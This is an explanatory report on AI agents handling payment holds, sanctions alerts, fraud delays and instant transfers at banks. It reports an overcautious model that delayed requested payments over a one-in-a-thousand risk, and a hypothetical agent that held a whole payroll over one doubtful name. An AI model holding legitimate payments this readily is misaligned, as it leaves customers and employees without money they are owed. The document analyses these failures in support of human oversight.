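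The threshold for holding a payment is higher when a delay would be expensive. If a hospital abroad will cancel an operation unless it receives a deposit today, a wrong hold might cost the patient $2,000. The threshold then rises to about 36%, so the bank should release the deposit unless it has fairly strong evidence of fraud.

Suppose a British company is paying wages to 60 employees in Poland, and an agent holds the whole batch on Friday evening because one name looks wrong. All 60 may go without their wages over the weekend, and some may miss a rent payment. The agent should have held only that payment and released the other 59.

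A missed settlement deadline can be even worse. A company that pays a day late for shares or a building may owe a penalty or lose the deal, since the seller may have found another buyer by the time the bank lifts the hold.

To limit this harm, the bank could let customers mark a payment as urgent. Thieves will mark theirs as urgent too, so a person should review marked payments sooner, but the mark alone shouldn't release the money. The bank could also limit an agent's hold to two hours for wages and medical bills and one working day for most other payments. A person must decide before the time runs out, because if the payment were released automatically, a thief would only have to wait.

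### An AI cash manager that preferred to wait

Some evidence suggests that an agent may hold payments too readily. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, tested whether an AI model could manage a bank's cash in a wholesale payment system, which settles large payments between banks individually and immediately. Setting aside money for these payments is expensive, so a bank's cash manager may delay some of them until money arrives from other banks.

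The researchers gave invented situations to OpenAI's o3 model through ChatGPT. In the simplest, a bank had $10 available and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment might arrive later. The model delayed both small payments in all ten runs. It still delayed both every time when the chance of the urgent payment was cut to 0.5%, and in seven runs out of ten at 0.1%.

The prompt didn't include the consequences of a delay, so there was no strictly correct answer. But it is very cautious to stop two payments that customers have already requested because of a one-in-a-thousand chance of another. If those payments were wages, the employees would probably object to the delay.

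The second situation had waiting payments of $1 and $2, a 90% chance that another bank would pay in $2, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next period. In nine runs out of ten, the model sent only the $1, which Aldasoro and Desai call not fully optimal. If the $2 arrived, the bank could have sent its own $2 payment and still had $10 for the urgent one. If it didn't arrive, sending even $1 would leave the bank short. Getting the same answer across repeated runs therefore doesn't guarantee that the decision is good.

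In the third situation, the model had to choose how much money to set aside before a series of payments. It chose $5 in eight runs out of ten, which was sensible, but its reasoning was weaker. It put the probability of having to borrow at 0.045%, assuming this would happen only if incoming payments failed in both periods. In fact, one missing payment was enough to leave the bank short for an urgent $10 payment, and the chance of that was about 1.8%. A reviewer who checked only the $5 figure would have missed the error.

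Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT's agent mode complete an online questionnaire. One question described several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human help with suspicious instructions like these. That is encouraging, but they don't report how often it was right, so a bank can't use the result to estimate how many frauds would get through.

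The test situations were also much simpler than a working day at a bank, and the models are now old. A repeat of the main tests with GPT-5 gave similar results, but newer models might do better. Aldasoro and Desai describe the tests more modestly in the later journal version, asking whether AI models can "assist with" cash management.

The experiment was also limited to one agent, which considered only its own bank's costs. Suppose three banks each owe the next one $10 million, in a circle. If all three banks' agents wait to receive money before sending any, no payment will move. A person at one bank can call the others and agree to go first. Aldasoro and Desai recommend more research on how agents would coordinate, and keeping a human in the loop for high-stakes decisions.

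### A possible sanctions match

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers American sanctions. In its 2022 guidance on instant payments, OFAC warns that a payment of any amount could violate them. A bank can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know that the payee was under sanctions. Depending on the sanctions, the bank generally has to freeze the money or reject the payment, and report the action to OFAC.

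These rules can affect the Leeds importer because banks usually route dollar payments through the United States. The correspondent bank in New York has to follow American sanctions law even though the importer and the supplier are both outside the country.

Human approval has a narrower role here than in lending. A manager can approve a risky loan because the bank is willing to accept the risk, but she can't approve a payment to a sanctioned company for that reason. She has to find out whether the payee is the company on the sanctions list. If it is, the payment can go ahead only where the law allows it, for example under an official licence for humanitarian aid. Someone with legal training should check that the licence covers the payment.

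OFAC wants each bank to base its controls on its own risks. It considers payments less risky if they fit a pattern the bank has already checked, and riskier if they are unusually large or go to a new foreign payee. The importer's thirtieth payment to the same supplier might therefore need less attention than the first. But the bank has to repeat its checks when the sanctions lists change, because a supplier it has already checked may have been added.

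OFAC also encourages banks to use AI tools, where appropriate, to reduce false alarms. It doesn't say whether a tool may clear an alert on its own. A cautious bank would let its agent clear one alone only when at least two verified facts rule out the match, such as a different date of birth in a passport and a different nationality in company records.

### Suspected fraud and the UK's four-day delay

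The customer is often the victim in a fraud case, and the bank can ask her about the payment. Since 30 October 2024, British banks have had more time to do this. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank can delay a payment by up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. A bank that receives the instruction on a Thursday may have until the following Wednesday.

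The bank needs an objective factual basis for its suspicion. Under the guidance, an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, although it may be a good reason to ask questions. A fraud score of 87 out of 100 would therefore be a poor basis by itself. An agent should record the facts behind the score, such as a payee's name that doesn't match the account, or a customer who says that "the bank's security team" told her to move her savings.

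The delay is meant to let the bank contact the customer or others who can help, such as the police, and it must last no longer than necessary. An agent that places a hold and leaves it in a queue for three days would waste most of the time the law allows. The bank could require someone to attempt contact within an hour of the hold.

If the bank is still suspicious after four days but has learned nothing new, it must apply the ordinary conditions for refusing a payment, because the delay gives it no extra right to refuse. This decision needs a person, because refusing the payment may not protect the customer. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, respondents to its consultation pointed out that a victim who trusts the thief may pay through another bank. The regulator confirmed that banks can use the delay to try to talk the victim out of paying.

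The bank must reimburse the customer for interest and charges that the delay causes, such as a late fee on her credit card. But it doesn't have to pay for wider losses, such as an investment she was too late to make, so its own costs don't reflect the full harm of a wrong hold.

This power doesn't cover the importer's payment to Vietnam. The government's draft of *The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024) limits it to sterling payments that banks carry out entirely within the UK. An explanatory memorandum on the legal site Better Regulation gives the same limit. A bank that programmed its agent to hold any suspicious payment for four days couldn't rely on this power for cross-border payments. It would need another legal basis, such as its contract with the importer or a law on financial crime.

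Releasing a fraud hold is harder to automate than placing one. Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC's framework singles out systems that release holds as a higher-consequence use. One difficulty is that a thief who has taken over a customer's account can answer the agent's questions in the banking app and confirm that the payment is genuine. An employee who calls the customer on a number the bank has had on file for years gets much better evidence.

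### What the bank can tell the customer

If a payment lacks an address, the bank can tell the importer exactly what it needs. If the bank delays a payment under the UK power, it must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything she needs to do by the end of the next business day, unless telling her would be unlawful. The Financial Conduct Authority adds that if the bank starts to suspect the customer herself, it doesn't have to share those concerns with her.

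In the UK and the US, a bank that has reported suspected money laundering to the authorities generally can't tell the customer about the report, because she might move the money or destroy evidence. Lawyers call such a disclosure "tipping off". British banks must decide separately whether they can delay a payment and whether they must report it, so a bank that delays a payment over suspected fraud hasn't necessarily reported anyone.

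A chat agent could tip off a customer without mentioning a report. If it explains most delays in detail but says "I can't discuss this" whenever the bank has filed a report, criminals would soon learn what that answer means. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping investigation records where the chat agent can't read them and giving it one approved message for several kinds of delay. If the customer keeps asking, a trained employee should take over.

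### Which holds could an agent lift?

A bank could set an agent's authority to release payments according to the reason for the hold:

| Reason for the hold | Agent may release if | A person decides if |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong data | A verified record supplies the detail and the payment passes every check again | The repair changes a name or country, or the records disagree |
| Suspected fraud | The payment is small, the customer has often paid this account before, and nothing suggests that someone else controls hers | Anything else applies |
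| Possible sanctions match | At least two verified facts rule it out | Any doubt remains |

The bank can also require a person to approve every release above a set value. That limit wouldn't be enough by itself, because small payments can break sanctions law too.

A payment may have several holds at once. Suppose the importer's payment lacks a postcode and the supplier's name resembles one on a sanctions list. Adding the postcode should lift only the hold for missing data. If the bank's system records just one status, "held", an agent that adds the postcode could release the payment before anyone has checked the name.

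### Why ten seconds leaves no time for approval

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) covers instant transfers in euros, including those between EU countries. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send these transfers at any time. Banks in EU countries with other currencies generally have until July 2027.

In an instant payment, the payee's bank must make the money available within ten seconds after the payer's bank receives the order. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation in that time, it must immediately restore the payer's account to its earlier state. A bank therefore has to complete or reject the payment, and can't hold it for an hour while someone reviews it.

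Even a reviewer who needed only 30 seconds would be too slow, so people have to decide before the payment arrives. Suppose an agent proposes refusing any instant payment above €5,000 to a payee the customer added the same day. The bank tests the rule on last month's payments and finds it would have stopped 1,500 of them, including 90 frauds. A fraud manager can then decide whether stopping 90 frauds is worth refusing 1,410 genuine payments. She might approve the rule if those customers could easily use an ordinary transfer, which leaves time for a check.

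A person can still approve some payments before the ten seconds begin. If a customer schedules a payment for Friday, the ten seconds run from the agreed time on Friday, so the bank can examine the payment on Wednesday. A company can also have an employee approve its own agent's payments before sending the order to the bank.

The regulation also gives customers some decisions. Before a customer authorises a transfer, her bank must offer to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn her if it doesn't, but she can still go ahead. If her company uses an agent to make payments, however, the warning may go to software whose task is to clear invoices. The company should have its agent pass every mismatch to an employee.

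Customers can also ask their bank to cap the amount they send by instant transfer, per day or per payment. The cap is a useful control on a company's agent because the bank enforces it, but it works only if the agent can't change it.

### Checking customers once a day

Banks used to compare the payer and payee of each instant payment with the sanctions lists. The European Union found that this flagged a very large number of transfers, mostly in error. Banks couldn't investigate the alerts in time, so they rejected the payments.

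The regulation now requires banks that offer instant payments to check all their customers against the EU's lists of people and organisations whose assets are frozen. They must do this at least once every calendar day and immediately after a change to the lists. While processing an instant payment, they must not repeat that check on the payer or payee. The payer's bank and the payee's bank therefore rely on each other to have checked their own customers.

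If a bank checks customers against sanctions lists separately from their payments, an employee can investigate a possible match without holding up a payment. An agent can collect the passports and company records for that investigation. But if the EU adds a name at 6 pm, a customer with a very similar name could send money at 6:01. The bank therefore needs a rule, approved beforehand, on which matches should block an account until someone has checked them.

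EU countries must be able to fine banks that fail to screen their customers. The maximum fine must be at least 10% of annual turnover for a company and at least €5 million for an individual. A manager who lets an agent clear customer matches on its own therefore has a personal reason to check the agent's error rate.

The law firm HFW explains that the ban on repeating the check covers only targeted financial sanctions that the EU has adopted under a particular treaty article. It doesn't cover trade sanctions or American and British sanctions. A German bank that screens an instant payment against an American list and gets an alert still has only ten seconds, so it will probably reject the payment. An employee can investigate afterwards and record that the match was false, which would let the next payment to the same person through.

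OFAC encourages the designers of instant payment systems to let banks take a suspicious payment out of the automatic process and investigate it. It also wants the systems to let banks exchange messages about alerts. OFAC warns that without those messages, a bank may send payments without enough information or stop large numbers of harmless ones. This approach leaves room for human approval, but some payments will no longer be instant.

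### Clearing 10,000 sanctions alerts

Suppose a bank screens one million ordinary cross-border payments and gets 10,000 alerts, of which 48 are true matches. Spending ten minutes on each alert would take reviewers 1,667 hours. A team that clears 1,000 alerts a day would need ten days, so some innocent customers would wait that long for their payments to go through.

Suppose an agent examines the alerts first. It correctly clears 95% of the 9,952 false ones, which leaves 498. It also wrongly clears 1% of the true matches, an average of 0.48 per batch of a million payments, or about one every two batches. People can review the remaining 545 or so alerts in little more than half a day.

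The reviewers will miss some matches too. Suppose they overlook 10% of the true ones when they spend ten minutes on an alert, but only 3% when they spend 30:

| Arrangement | Alerts for people | Staff hours | True matches missed per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything for 10 minutes | 10,000 | 1,667 | 4.8 |
| Agent first, then 10 minutes each | 545 | 91 | 5.2 |
| Agent first, then 30 minutes each | 545 | 273 | 1.9 |

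If the bank doesn't reinvest any of the staff time it saves, it misses slightly more matches than before. If it uses some of that time for slower reviews, it misses far fewer and still needs only about a sixth of the original staff time. Reviewers may also become more alert, because about one in 11 of their cases is now a true match, compared with one in 208 before.

### Is one missed match acceptable?

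Under sanctions law, each missed match may be a violation, whether an agent or a person let it through, even if the bank misses only one per two million payments. But no arrangement in the table catches every match, and the original screening software may have missed others among the 990,000 payments that raised no alert. A bank that rejected the agent for sometimes missing a match would have to reject its human reviewers for the same reason.

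Using the agent seems reasonable if total misses fall, as they do with the slower reviews. Using it only to save 1,576 hours while missing more matches would be hard to defend, because the bank would be knowingly accepting more violations to cut costs, and its own records would be evidence of that.

The average of 0.48 also doesn't reflect the risk that the agent repeats one mistake. If it doesn't recognise one spelling of a sanctioned company's name, that company could send 50 payments before anyone noticed. The damage depends on the amounts too, so people could review every alert on a payment above $1 million, even when the agent is confident that the alert is false.

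Random sampling is a poor way to find matches the agent has missed. The agent clears about 9,455 alerts in each batch. If staff re-examine 500 of them, they have only about a 2.5% chance of finding a missed match, even if they never overlook one. On average, they would find one about every 39 batches, during which the agent would miss around 19.

Staff would do better to check the cleared alerts where a mistake is most likely. If 60% of the agent's misses are among the 500 cleared alerts with the closest name matches, checking those 500 would reveal a miss about once every three or four batches. The bank could also run a second screening program on everything the agent clears.

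The bank needs test cases to measure the miss rate, which is the share of true matches the agent wrongly clears. If a batch has 48 true matches and no known misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. If the bank plants 2,000 altered versions of real matches and the agent wrongly clears 20, the rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%. The altered versions should include misspellings, translated names and companies with hidden owners, since an agent that handles one kind well may handle another badly.

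When the bank finds a miss, it should search for every other payment to the same person or company. It should also stop the agent from clearing similar alerts until someone understands what went wrong.

### Agents that investigate financial crime

In May 2026, FIS, which supplies technology to banks, announced a Financial Crimes AI Agent that it was developing with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models (FIS, 2026). The agent investigates possible money laundering by collecting evidence from a bank's systems, comparing a customer's activity with known criminal methods and passing the riskiest cases to human investigators. FIS named BMO and Amalgamated Bank among the first planned users and intended to offer the agent more widely in the second half of the year.

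FIS said in a press release, before the agent was widely available, that the agent would cut investigations from hours to minutes. This is more a sales promise than a measured result. Speed is also weak evidence of accuracy, because an agent could finish every case in two minutes while ignoring payments through relatives' accounts.

The announcement describes an agent that prepares cases for people, not one that releases payments. This fits the Financial Stability Board's June draft, which found that payment firms made particularly strong use of AI to check customers' identities and analyse risky behaviour. The draft also reported that some operators of payment and settlement systems were exploring AI for settlement, which is far short of letting an agent move money alone.

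Even an agent that only ranks cases affects which ones people review. Suppose a bank has 2,000 possible money-laundering cases a month and its investigators have time for 300. If they work down the agent's list, nobody will look at the other 1,700. To check the ranking, the investigators could replace 20 of their 300 cases with random ones from the bottom of the list. If three of those 20 turned out to be serious, the bank would know that the agent was ranking serious cases too low to be reviewed.
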